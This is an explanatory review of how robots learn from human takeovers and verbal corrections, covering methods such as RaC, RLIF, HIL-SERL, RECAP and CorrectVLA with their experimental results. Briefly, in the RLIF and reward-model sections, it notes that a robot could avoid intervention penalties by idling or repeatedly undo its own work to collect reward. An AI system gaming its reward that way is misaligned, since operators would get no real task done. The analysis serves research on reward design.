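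- **Hanging a shirt:** take a hanger off a rack, pass it to the other gripper, insert it into both sides of the collar, and hang the shirt up.
- **Sealing a container:** place a lid on a container and snap down four tabs, turning the container halfway through.
- **Packing a takeout box:** take one box from a stack, scoop a burger into it with a spatula, close the lid and tuck in the locking tab.

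In 60 trials of shirt hanging, the robot completed every step 78.3% of the time. On their project page, Hu and colleagues separately list 48 successes in 60 trials (80%), with uncut video of the trials. They also report that RaC matched the best known results for comparable tasks after ten rounds of takeovers for the container and nine for the takeout box.

The tenfold saving in data comes from comparing the shirt result with those of other laboratories.

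| Project | Training data for hanging shirts | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| RaC | 5 hours | 78.3% |
| ALOHA Unleashed | 5,345 demonstrations, about 89 hours | 75.0% |
| Seed GR-3 | 116 hours, plus images and text | about 63.6% |

This comparison is suggestive but rough. The laboratories used different robots, and Seed GR-3's also had to turn its base to reach the rack. Hu and colleagues estimated the 89 hours by assuming one minute per demonstration, and they estimated Seed GR-3's success rate from a diagram. With 60 trials, RaC's success rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the result does not show that RaC is more reliable than ALOHA Unleashed. The difference in data is still too large for these problems to explain, although RaC's data budget leaves out the time people spent watching runs that needed no help.

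A fairer comparison used the same robot and policy for each method. For shirt hanging, RaC needed at most half as much human data as training on full demonstrations to reach the same performance. It also consistently did better than HG-DAgger, which did better than full demonstrations. This supports at least a twofold reduction in human data from the method itself. Other differences between the projects may explain part of the rest of the tenfold figure.

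Recovery is rare in ordinary robot data. Hu and colleagues examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found at least one recovery in 3.68% of episodes and at least one correction in 16.58%. Their own operators also tended to continue with the task when no rule required them to recover first. In a simulated assembly task, they recorded about three frames of correction for every frame of recovery, and later about ten. With the rule, the ratio stayed between one and two. Ending the episode after each takeover also improved learning in the same task, even when operators did not have to recover first.

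### The value of a second attempt

Hu and colleagues argue that recovery is often easier to learn than the task itself. For example, a robot can insert a hanger into a collar in only a few ways, but it can start another attempt from almost any position above the shirt. A policy that can return to such a position does not have to succeed the first time.

Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds 60% of the time, and after a failure the robot manages to recover 90% of the time. The chance of failing and then recovering is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36, so the chance of success within three attempts is

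0.6 + 0.36 × 0.6 + 0.36² × 0.6 ≈ 0.89

Without recovery, the chance of succeeding at a step would be 0.6. The difference grows when several steps must all succeed. For five such steps, the chance of completing the task is about 8% with one attempt at each step and 57% with up to three attempts.

More attempts cannot make up for poor recovery. The probability of never succeeding falls exponentially with the number of retries, as Hu and colleagues write, but only if recovery never fails. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success and recovery works 90% of the time, even unlimited attempts raise the success rate to only 0.6 / (1 − 0.36), or about 94%, because the robot eventually gets stuck in the remaining cases. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but a robot that misjudges the position of a collar may miss it the same way every time.

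In Hu and colleagues' experiments, policies from later rounds of RaC recovered more often and succeeded more often, with a nearly linear relationship between the two. The researchers compare this to language models that solve more problems when they reason for longer. But the later policies were also trained on more data of every kind, so the correlation does not show how much of the improvement came from recovery. A stronger test would limit how many times a single policy may retry.

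### When imitating and preferring a correction disagree

A recovery segment is good training data for an imitation learner even though it moves the robot further from finishing the task. When an operator pulls a caught hanger back out of a collar, the learner only has to learn to do the same when a hanger is caught. It does not estimate whether the shirt is now closer to the rack.

A reward model has to make that judgement, and it can learn from short clips that backing out is a mistake, as with the rehung shirt. Labelling those clips in the operator's favour may instead teach it that taking hangers out of shirts is valuable in itself, and a policy trained with that model could insert and remove the same hanger repeatedly.

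The opposite disagreement occurs when a takeover saves the task clumsily, so that it should be preferred but not copied in full. This seems to be common. In the study of eight people supervising a simulated robot, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the person's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrected steps. Labelling the person's action as better at every corrected step would therefore be wrong about a third to a half of the time. The estimates account for the rest of the task, so they should not penalise a useful recovery just because it undoes progress. But they come from a learned reference policy, so they may be inaccurate for unusual actions.

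Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, combine imitation and preference in a different way. Their operators wear a headset that shows where the arm is about to go, so they can take over before it makes a mistake. During the takeover, the policy continues to predict what it would do next, and the learner pairs each rejected prediction, A⁻, with the actions the robot actually carried out from the same state, A⁺. Both last 1.5 seconds. The policy continues to imitate the original demonstrations but learns from corrections through the loss

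L = −log σ(β(ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)))

where ℓ is the policy's ordinary imitation loss for a sequence of actions and β sets how sharply the learner separates the two. The loss falls as the policy becomes more likely to produce the correction than the rejected prediction. Because there is no separate reward model, the policy learns to back out in a particular state without learning that backing out is valuable everywhere.

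On four real tasks, with five episodes of corrections in each condition, this method achieved an average success rate of 70.3% with one kind of policy, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. With a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that maps camera images and a verbal instruction to robot actions, the average was 76.9%, compared with 57.8% for HG-DAgger. The two methods differ in both the timing of takeovers and the training loss, so the improvement can't be attributed to either change alone.

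The same paper identifies a possible drawback of RaC. A hanger approaching a collar looks much the same whether it is about to go in or about to miss. If many of the training examples near the collar show the hanger backing out, the policy may abandon attempts that would have worked. Jiang and colleagues found about ten times as many unnecessary recoveries in successful runs when they trained policies on corrections made after mistakes instead of before them. RaC deliberately collects more recovery data, so it could be especially prone to this problem. The link Hu and colleagues found between recovery and success does not rule out this possibility. Still, a robot needs some recovery data, because a preview of its own motion cannot show the operator that a shirt is about to slip.

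The best state to return to may also depend on the policy. *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark for robots that have gone off course, found that one policy can often recover from a state that is difficult for another. Recovery data collected with one policy may therefore be less useful for its successor. The benchmark also separates the two halves of RaC's first rule. One test starts the robot 30 steps earlier. The other leaves the robot where it is and gives control to a second policy for 30 steps. Neither test involves a person, but the same design could show whether human takeovers help more by returning the robot to a familiar state or by showing it how to continue.

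Even a careful operator may produce awkward takeovers when a robot has many joints to control. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, therefore assumes that takeovers vary in quality and does not treat them all as examples to copy.

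## Interventions in reinforcement learning

A policy that only copies takeovers learns the operator's hesitations and detours along with their skill, and it can't discover a faster route. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, observes the results, and shifts towards actions that lead to more reward. It can therefore outperform the person correcting it, provided it uses their corrections for something other than imitation.

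Several of these methods learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over many updates, this passes information backwards. The state just before a success becomes valuable, then the state before that, and so on. The policy learns to choose actions with high values.

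### Interventions as penalties

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong et al., 2023) uses the operator's decision to intervene as the only reward. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. The operator's actions are also added to the training data, but the robot does not imitate them. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A robot that imitated the driver would learn to brake late, whereas one trained to avoid takeovers should learn to stay out of that situation.

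If γ is 0.99, an action that makes a takeover inevitable 20 steps later gets a value of about −0.99²⁰, or −0.82, while an action that avoids takeovers altogether gets 0. Expert Intervention Learning had to label a fixed number of steps before each takeover as bad. In reinforcement learning, the penalty spreads back to earlier actions without a fixed cutoff, so at the fork described by Spencer and colleagues it would reach the choice of the left road.

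The method needs people to intervene when the robot acts badly, but it does not need them to act well afterwards. In simulation, Luo and colleagues model this with two separate abilities. One policy supplies the person's actions, and a reference value function, Q_ref, supplies their judgement. With a_h for the person's action and a_r for the robot's, the person intervenes with probability 0.95 if

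Q_ref(s, a_h) > Q_ref(s, a_r) + δ

and with probability 0.05 otherwise, where δ is the smallest difference they act on. The table shows some of the results. Figures for the pen are success rates, and for the other tasks 100 is the score of a strong reference policy.

| Simulated task | Operator's own level | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
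| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Robots trained with weak operators did far better than the operators themselves. Imitation was still competitive when the operator was strong and in control most of the time. HG-DAgger, an imitation method, scored 113 at walking when a strong operator took over at random for about 85% of the steps.

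Poor judgement by the operator lowered scores more than poor control did. In the walking task, an operator with poor control but good judgement produced a score of 103. One with good control but poor judgement produced an average of 79, with very large differences between runs, and one who was poor at both produced 34.

Luo and colleagues also derive a bound that reflects this. Let the shortfall of a policy be the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. Then

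shortfall of RLIF ≤ min(shortfall of the person's judgement, shortfall of their actions) + δε / (1 − γ)

where the first shortfall belongs to the reference policy behind Q_ref, and ε measures how often the robot departs from that policy or from the person's. The matching bound for DAgger contains only the shortfall of the person's actions.

The intervention formula compares the robot's action with the person's own, so a poor operator would almost never interrupt a robot that was equally poor in the same way. The robot could avoid nearly all the penalties by copying that operator. The proof of the bound assumes a stricter person, who also intervenes when the robot falls short of the reference policy. In the experiments, expert recordings may also have helped the robot. It began the walking task with ten recordings of expert walking, all with a reward of zero, which in effect marked them as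 behaviour nobody would interrupt. These recordings cannot explain the whole result, because the score was only 19 when the weak operator intervened at random. In the hopping task, which started with 50 expert recordings, random interventions were enough for a score of 75, so the timing of interventions explains less of the success there.

A human operator taught a robot arm to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After six rounds, which took 20 minutes, the arm succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, reaching a 95% success rate after seven rounds.

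Less attentive people may provide a less useful signal. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that supervisors reacted more to stalled progress than to the quality of individual actions. RLIF can tolerate some delay because the penalty spreads back to earlier actions. But if the robot has already begun to recover when the person steps in, the largest penalty falls on the recovery. The reward contains no bonus for finishing the task, so people must also interrupt an idle robot. Otherwise it can avoid every penalty by doing nothing, much like the simulated lander that learned to stay away from the ground.

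### Corrections as extra experience

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which rewards the robot for completing the task. The researchers first train an image classifier to recognise success, using about 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples. The robot gets a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for gripper movements in some tasks. It then practises while an operator watches and takes over when it gets stuck or is about to go wrong.

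The learner keeps two stores of data. One begins with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the other collects the robot's own experience. The operator's corrective steps go into both, while the robot's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch draws half its examples from each store, so corrections have more influence than their number alone would give them. The loss for the value function is

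L = (Q(s, a) − (r + γ Q(s′, a′)))²

and the policy learns to choose actions with high Q, with a bonus for keeping some randomness. No term rewards it for matching the operator. If a takeover gets a memory card into its slot by a clumsy route, Q learns that the states along the way can lead to success, and the robot can then look for a better route between them.

Discounting also encourages the robot to finish quickly. With γ at 0.99, a success after 50 steps is worth 0.61 at the start, and one after 100 steps is worth 0.37.

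Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation learning on a range of assembly and handling tasks. For most tasks, they trained the imitation policy with HG-DAgger, using the same number of episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of interventions.

| Task | Training time with HIL-SERL | Success: imitation | Success: HIL-SERL | Time per attempt: imitation | Time per attempt: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
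| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard part | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

Across all tasks, HIL-SERL averaged 100% success and 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 49.7% and 9.6 seconds for imitation. Through practice, the robot also learned to grasp objects again after someone forced its gripper open. In RaC, operators have to demonstrate recoveries like this.

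The comparison does not isolate the value of using corrections differently, because HIL-SERL also had a success signal and learned from its own attempts. A second experiment came closer to measuring what the corrections contributed by removing them and giving the robot 200 demonstrations at the start instead of about 20. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard part, but stayed at 100% for flipping the object. Corrections therefore mattered most where the robot had to keep adjusting its movements during contact. The robot also reached 100% with demonstrations and practice alone on another fast task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower.

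Operators can still mislead the robot even when all the actions they demonstrate are good. Luo and colleagues warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these make the value function too optimistic, particularly early in training. This is probably because Q assigns high values to early states based on successes that only the operator can yet achieve. The researchers found that robots improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let them explore.

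The success classifier is another weak point. It was usually more than 95% accurate on test images, but each attempt produces many images. If a classifier wrongly labeled 1% of images as successes, and the errors were independent, an attempt with 50 images would have a 39% chance of at least one false reward. The researchers collected extra examples to correct such errors when needed.

### Corrections labelled by estimated advantage

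Updating a large policy by following the slope of a value function is difficult, especially if the policy generates actions through many small refinements. For its vision-language-action models, the robotics company Physical Intelligence instead uses RECAP, described in *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). RECAP trains on demonstrations, autonomous attempts and takeovers together, and labels the actions as good or bad.

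People first record whether each episode succeeded. The robot gets a reward of −1 for every step before the end, then 0 for success or a large negative number for failure. A value function V(o), where o includes the camera images and the instruction, learns to predict the total from any moment in an episode. In successful episodes, this is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action is then

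A = (r_t + … + r_{t+N−1}) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

In the main training stage, N is 50 steps, or one second. Suppose V predicts 400 more steps at the start of that second and 330 at the end. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400, or 20, because the robot made 20 steps more progress than expected. If V instead predicts 370 at the end, the advantage is −20.

RECAP reduces this number to an indicator, I, which is true if A exceeds a threshold. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counts as positive. The policy then learns from all the data with the loss

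L = −log π(a | o) − α log π(a | I, o)

where α weights the second term. In practice, the researchers leave the indicator out of 30% of the examples instead of choosing a value for α. The indicator reaches the model as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Bad actions stay in the training data, but the robot learns to associate them with the negative label. At deployment, the operators set the label to positive.

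RECAP gives every human corrective action a positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they acknowledge that experts' corrections vary in quality and cannot improve subtle aspects of performance such as speed. They rely on corrections to fix large mistakes and on autonomous practice to refine the rest.

The forced label brings back part of the problem with imitation, because a slow or clumsy correction gets the same label as an excellent one. Poor corrections could be common, since Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that many corrective actions were no better than the robot's own. Physical Intelligence's operators are probably more skilled, but the company did not report a similar measurement. Hi-ORS, a more cautious method described in the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), keeps corrected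 episodes only if they pass a reward-based filter. *ROVE*, which allows for unreliable takeovers, labels a humanoid robot's training data by comparing estimated advantages with a threshold.

RECAP more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) on two of the hardest practical tasks, compared with the same model before it trained on its own attempts and corrections. A robot trained with RECAP made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, and its success rate was above 90% on every task except folding varied laundry.

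| Task | Autonomous episodes | Episodes with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round | None | Throughput up 50% after two rounds |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assembling boxes | 600 per round | 360 per round | Throughput doubled after two rounds |
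| Folding one T-shirt to a strict standard | About 1,000 | None or 658 | 97% success |

None of these experiments shows how much the corrections contributed, because the researchers did not repeat any task with and without them. The first task shows that a robot can improve without corrections. Comparing different tasks cannot isolate the effect of corrections, since the tasks differ in difficulty and in how much room the robot had to improve. The experiment in the last row might have helped, but the paper's descriptions of it conflict. The main text says the robot learned without any intervention data, while the appendix lists 280 and 378 correction episodes.

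In a separate test with the same data, RECAP achieved much higher throughput than two standard reinforcement-learning methods, so its way of using advantages seems to matter. According to the appendix, the first task left out corrections because the robot became hard to correct once it folded almost as fast as the demonstrators.

Other developers have adopted similar training cycles. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) combines autonomous attempts with expert takeovers and also sets the advantage indicator to positive at deployment. Its recording software removes the abrupt transitions where a takeover begins or ends, which could otherwise teach the policy unintended movements. Since October 2026, outside developers have been able to fine-tune Physical Intelligence's latest models on their own data, according to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). This could make it easier for them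 to compare training data with and without corrections.

### Preferences applied directly to the policy

During a takeover, the robot's intended action and the person's action form a pair, and the policy can learn to favour one over the other without a separate reward model. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, get several pairs from each intervention. Their system shows the evaluator where a simulated car will be over the next second if it repeats its current action. If the evaluator takes over, the learner assumes that their action, a_h, would also have been better than the car's action, a_r, in the first L predicted states. For each of those states s̃, the loss is

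L_pref = −log σ(β log π(a_h | s̃) − β log π(a_r | s̃))

The policy also imitates the evaluator's actions in the states they really visited.

The choice of L involves a trade-off. If a driver steers left to avoid a parked car, steering left is probably still right 0.4 seconds later, but after a few seconds it could take the car off the road. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the policy's shortfall compared with the person grows at most in proportion to

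√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε is the remaining training error, δ_pref measures how much the copied labels differ from what the person would do, and δ_dist measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the car visits. Increasing L makes δ_pref larger and δ_dist smaller. In the driving task, an L of four steps, or 0.4 seconds, worked best.

After 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them controlled by a real person, the car succeeded in 76% of test drives. Intervention Weighted Regression reached 23% with 5,200 human-controlled steps. The car learned efficiently but remained worse than its teacher, who succeeded 95% of the time when driving alone. The car had no task reward from which it could have learned to do better.

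In further tests with a simulated expert, success was 81% with both the imitation and preference losses, 42% with imitation alone and 4% with preferences alone. Replacing the car's rejected actions with random ones reduced success to 38%, so training benefited from the car's actual mistakes. All the tests took place in simulation, and the method assumes that the expert always knows and performs the best correction.

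Jiang and colleagues pair each rejected prediction with what the arm actually did from the same state, so they do not have to guess what the operator would do in future states. Their method counts each prediction as rejected while the operator keeps control, and counts the latest one as accepted when the operator lets go. An operator who keeps control longer than necessary therefore labels good predictions as bad.

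A smaller set of tests separated the effect of early corrections from that of the preference loss. The figures below are success rates averaged over four tasks, with 25 trials per task.

| Training loss | Corrections after mistakes | Corrections before mistakes | A mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Preference | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Early corrections made little difference to imitation. The preference loss worked well with early corrections but did slightly worse than imitation with corrections made after mistakes. Plain imitation on a mixture of three episodes of late corrections and two of early ones did about as well as the preference loss on early corrections, since a difference of two percentage points is far too small to matter with 100 trials. The clearest finding is that the preference loss did badly on the mixture.

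Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause. Late corrections may teach the robot to prefer backing away near an object, while early ones may teach it to prefer moving in. An imitation learner can keep both as options, but a preference learner also makes the rejected action in each pair less likely. Whatever the cause, this method currently depends on operators intervening consistently, which may be hard when they can foresee only some mistakes.

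Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, combine preferences with a task reward, so the robot can learn when to stop following the person. The robot learns Q from its own and the person's executed actions, as in HIL-SERL. For each intervention, the policy also gets the loss

L = g(s) · (‖a − a_h‖ − ‖a − a_r‖)

where a is the action it would take now and a_r is the action the person rejected. This pulls the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. The gate, g(s), sets the strength of the pull. Its training target in intervention states is

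σ(Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a))

and a separate loss pushes g towards zero in states the robot visits by itself. If Q rates the two actions equally, the target is 0.5. It rises when the person's action looks better and falls when the robot's does.

However, the gate may not open or close very far. The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so Q should stay roughly between 0 and 1, apart from a bonus for randomness. The target would then stay between about 0.27 and 0.73. Even if the robot had found a much better action, training would still pull it somewhat towards the person's action, and the task reward would need to outweigh that pull.

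Mo and colleagues tested the method on three real tasks.

| Success without human help | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 68% |

HIL-SERL scored low on the last two tasks, so its perfect results elsewhere do not automatically carry over, although here a competing team ran it with the same settings for every task. On the bell task, OHP-RL's success fell to 34% without the reinforcement-learning objective and to 76% with the gate fixed at 0.5.

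In another test, on the sandbag task, the operator gave less precise corrections, moving the arm away from danger without guiding it towards the goal. Success fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL, and from 66% to 30% with SiLRI, a method for imperfect interventions that partly imitates them. The drop was smaller when the robot treated the corrections as preferences and had a task reward to guide it.

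### How each method depends on the evaluator

The table compares the expected effects of two operators on these methods. One operator notices mistakes at once but handles the controls badly, while the other controls the robot well but steps in late. The effects are inferred from the update rules, since no experiment has compared all these methods with the same people.

| Method | Prompt but clumsy operator | Skilled but late operator |
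|---|---|---|
| RLIF | Little harm, because the timing supplies the reward | Penalises the wrong actions, possibly including a recovery |
| HIL-SERL | Slower learning if takeovers rarely end in success | Little harm to the reward, but more failures during training |
| RECAP | Copies clumsy actions, because all corrections get a positive label | Little harm, because the value function labels the steps before the takeover |
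| Predictive Preference Learning | Copies clumsy actions and prefers them in nearby states too | Misses the original mistake |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | Prefers clumsy actions even where the robot's were better | Teaches recovery, which may conflict with earlier corrections |
| OHP-RL | Some pull towards clumsy actions, which the task reward can outweigh | Misses the original mistake, but the task reward can still expose it |

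HIL-SERL, RECAP and OHP-RL depend less on the operator because they also have a signal for whether the task succeeded. Someone has to supply that signal by labelling episodes or training a classifier. This is easy when the task is inserting a memory card into a slot, but harder when success depends on preference, such as how closely a robot should pass a person. In those cases the operator's interventions may be the only evidence of what counts as success, and errors in when or how the operator intervenes are much harder to detect.

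## Correcting plans and behaviour in words

A takeover shows that the operator objected to something, but the robot has to work out what. In words, the operator can name the object, limit or step that was wrong. Words are particularly useful when a robot has a plan, because the person can change the plan before the arm moves, including parts that pushing the arm cannot change. In the cup example, "take it to the other desk" changes the goal, "keep away from the laptop" adds a constraint, and "close the laptop first" changes the order of the steps.

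A person can correct a plan this early only if they can see it. Most of the systems described here instead take corrections while the robot is acting or after it has failed.

### A sentence as an added cost

Sharma and colleagues use a planner that minimises a cost, so lower is better. The cost has a task part, C_T, such as the distance to the goal, and a safety part, C_B, which covers collisions and the limits of the joints. A neural network takes the person's sentence, an overhead image and the robot's position, and produces a third part, C_L:

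C_new = C_T + C_B + C_L, where C_L = C × M

C maps positions or speeds to costs, and M is a binary mask that marks where C applies. The planner then solves the problem again with the new total cost.

Suppose a planner assigns a cost of 10 to the straight path over the laptop and 13 to the detour. The correction "Stay away from the laptop" might add 8 to the cost of the straight path and 1 to that of the detour. The totals become 18 and 14, so the planner chooses the detour.

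A sentence can also give the planner an intermediate goal. If the arm is stuck behind a bottle, the correction "go to the left of the bottle" produces a mask that covers only a route to that spot. The planner ignores the original goal until the arm gets there, then resumes planning for the original goal.

The researchers trained the network on 100 simulated scenes, each with two to four household objects, and generated the sentences from templates. The planner alone got stuck in 6.4% of cases. One sentence got it unstuck in 81% of these cases, and a second raised the figure to 93%, which brought overall success from 94% to 99%.

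In those tests, the planner still had the goal's exact coordinates. When only the sentence specified where to go, the success rate fell to 69%, even in scenes the planner could normally solve. The success rate also depended heavily on the type of phrase.

| Type of phrase | Success |
|---|---|
| Faster or slower; simple directions | 100% |
| Stay away from an object | 95% |
| Above an object | 77% |
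| In front of an object | 76% |
| Below an object | 66% |
| Right of an object | 49% |
| Left of an object | 45% |
| Behind an object | 20% |

Distance explains part of the difference. "Left of" worked 82% of the time on short paths and 12% on long ones. On a real arm, the system handled 17 of 20 sentences with new wording, but only 4 of 10 that mentioned an object missing from the training data.

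### Changing a list of steps

A language model can plan a task as a list of steps and write the code that controls the robot during each one. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes DROC, an early system for correcting such plans. In the main example, a one-armed robot has to put scissors in a closed drawer. It reaches for the scissors first, which would leave it unable to open the drawer, so a person interrupts and tells it to open the drawer first.

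The language model, GPT-4, decides whether the correction concerns the plan or the current movement. Here it concerns the plan, so the model receives the correction, the current step and the original list, and writes a new list. If the gripper then misses the handle and the person says "move a little bit to the right", the model keeps the list and writes new code for the current step. Some corrections depend on earlier events. For example, "keep going" refers to the last movement, so the model has to look up what that movement was.

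After each step or plan, the model stores what might be useful later, such as a limit of the robot (it can hold only one thing), a user preference, or a number (how far to pull a drawer). For a new task, DROC looks for entries with a similar description and then compares images of the objects, because a grasp that works on a horizontal handle may not work on a knob.

On a real robot arm, DROC needed fewer than half as many corrections in the first round as Code as Policies, an earlier system that treats each correction as a new instruction. After two rounds, it needed few or none. For mistakes in plans, it averaged 0 to 0.67 corrections on new tasks, depending on the type of knowledge involved, compared with 1 to 1.5 for a version that stored whole plans instead of lessons. However, the corrections to movements came from three of the researchers, who knew how the system worked.

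*From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai et al., 2026) combines corrections from several users. If someone says the robot hit the table while moving, a language model can add the general advice to stay a safe height above the table. The system later groups similar corrections and turns them into reusable code, such as a function for opening doors. On new tasks, this worked better than recalling only the relevant corrections.

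### Whether stored corrections save effort later

In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether corrections on one task help with another. Their system, ARCHITECT, uses a language model to write the robot's program and to turn each correction into a skill, a short written rule with example code. The model receives all the stored skills before it writes the next program.

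In one correction, a person told the robot to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf, and only then let go. In the resulting skill, the arm moves down by up to 25 centimetres, stops when it meets a force of about 5 newtons, and opens the gripper. The person did not have to give a height, because the robot could find the shelf by touch.

Six participants corrected a real robot arm on two tasks: placing a cup upright on a table and a pasta box upright on a shelf. Each participant went through six conditions, which switched human corrections and the skill library on or off. The paper does not list the conditions individually, but they were presumably the cup task with and without corrections, and the box task with all four combinations of corrections and the skill library.

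Without corrections or stored skills, the robot failed the box task for all six participants. With the skills from each participant's cup session but no new corrections, it succeeded for four. In the conditions that allowed corrections, requests for help fell from an average of 4.67 per trial with an empty library to 0.83 with a filled one (p = 0.036). Three participants did not have to correct the robot.

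The evidence for saved effort is stronger than the evidence for transfer without help. Four improvements and no declines among six people give p = 0.125 on an exact paired test. The tasks were also similar, since both required a secure grasp and a gentle release.

The number of corrections may matter too. The box task succeeded for all three participants who had given at least two corrections on the cup task, but for only one of the three who had given a single correction. If the robot happens to grasp the cup well, nobody corrects its grasp, so the library contains nothing to prevent a bad grasp later.

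In a separate comparison on eight tasks, an expert gave up to five corrections per task. The resulting programs succeeded in 81% of trials on average, compared with 38% when a vision-language model gave the corrections. Programs corrected by the model did as well as those corrected by the expert on two simple pick-and-place tasks, but scored zero on three harder ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that people can spot physical problems more easily than the model can, such as a gripper that lets go too far above a surface.

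### Correcting a policy that has no written plan

Many policies choose actions directly from camera images, so there is no list of steps to edit. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) turns the user's correction into training data instead. The user stops the robot and types what it should have done. GPT-4 receives this correction and the positions of the robot and objects, then picks one simple movement from a list, such as a small step to the left. The learner adds this movement to the robot's actions from just before the stop and trains the policy to imitate the edited recording.

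Sirius ignores the robot's last actions before a takeover, whereas OLAF replaces them with better ones. The policy can then learn to avoid the mistake as well as recover from it. It also learns when the correction applies, because the edited recording links the new movement to what the robot observed at the time. A stored rule to "move left", by contrast, would be wrong whenever the target was on the right.

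The table averages the results from four simulated tasks in which the robot learned from verbal corrections without takeovers.

| How the learner treated the actions before the stop | Average success |
|---|---|
| Left them unchanged | 46% |
| GPT-4 edited them without the person's words | 55% |
| GPT-4 used a short correction, such as "Move closer to the cup" | 57% |
| GPT-4 used a detailed correction that included a direction | 64% |

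About half of the improvement did not depend on the person's words, although the person still decided when to stop the robot. Short corrections added only two percentage points, so the benefit of speaking came mainly from specific directions.

On a real arm, where an operator also took over after each stop, editing the earlier actions raised success from 35% to 74% on one task and from 53% to 71% on another. In simulation, adding OLAF to Sirius made little difference, partly because Sirius gives the edited actions little weight.

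Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, correct a vision-language-action model without retraining it. With their method, CorrectVLA, a person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model extracts the direction, size and timing, and the robot adds a short adjustment to the policy's actions:

a_corrected(t) = a(t) + w · φ(t)

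Here a(t) is the policy's action in the chosen direction, w is the size of the adjustment, and φ(t) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within the time window. "Slightly" sets w to 0.3–0.5 times the controller's largest step, "more" to 0.5–0.8 times, and "much" to 0.8–1 times. The robot reuses the same adjustment in later attempts.

This can only fix errors of distance, force or timing. Such errors accounted for just 22–23% of failed instructions when the researchers classified two models' failures on 90 simulated tasks. In most other cases, the robot had misunderstood the instruction or chosen the wrong object.

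A one-sentence correction could be very effective for the right kind of error. After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, its success at picking up and placing familiar objects fell to 10 out of 30 in each of two conditions, and corrections raised it to 30 out of 30 in both. With a new object, corrections raised success from 2 to 24 out of 30. Each correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write and was used for ten trials. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at zero even with corrections.

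The same adjustment can also spoil attempts that would have worked. In a simulated task with a mug and a microwave, it fixed 5 of 9 failures but spoiled 8 of 41 successes. The method works best when the robot makes the same mistake every time. The policy does not change, so each new kind of mistake needs a new sentence.

### Teaching a robot what matters

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a method from MIT and New York University that can use a sentence to add a feature the robot lacks, such as a cup's angle. Sentences change which features are in the robot's weighted reward, and demonstrations set the weights.

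A language model can make three kinds of edit:

- **Add:** after "Don't spill coffee on my laptop", it writes code that measures the distance to the laptop.
- **Generalise:** it widens that feature to cover all electronics.
- **Mask:** it removes a feature that no longer matters, such as the distance to a bowl.

In seven small simulated scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. In separate tests of the individual edits, the language model made the wrong change in 4–9% of trials.

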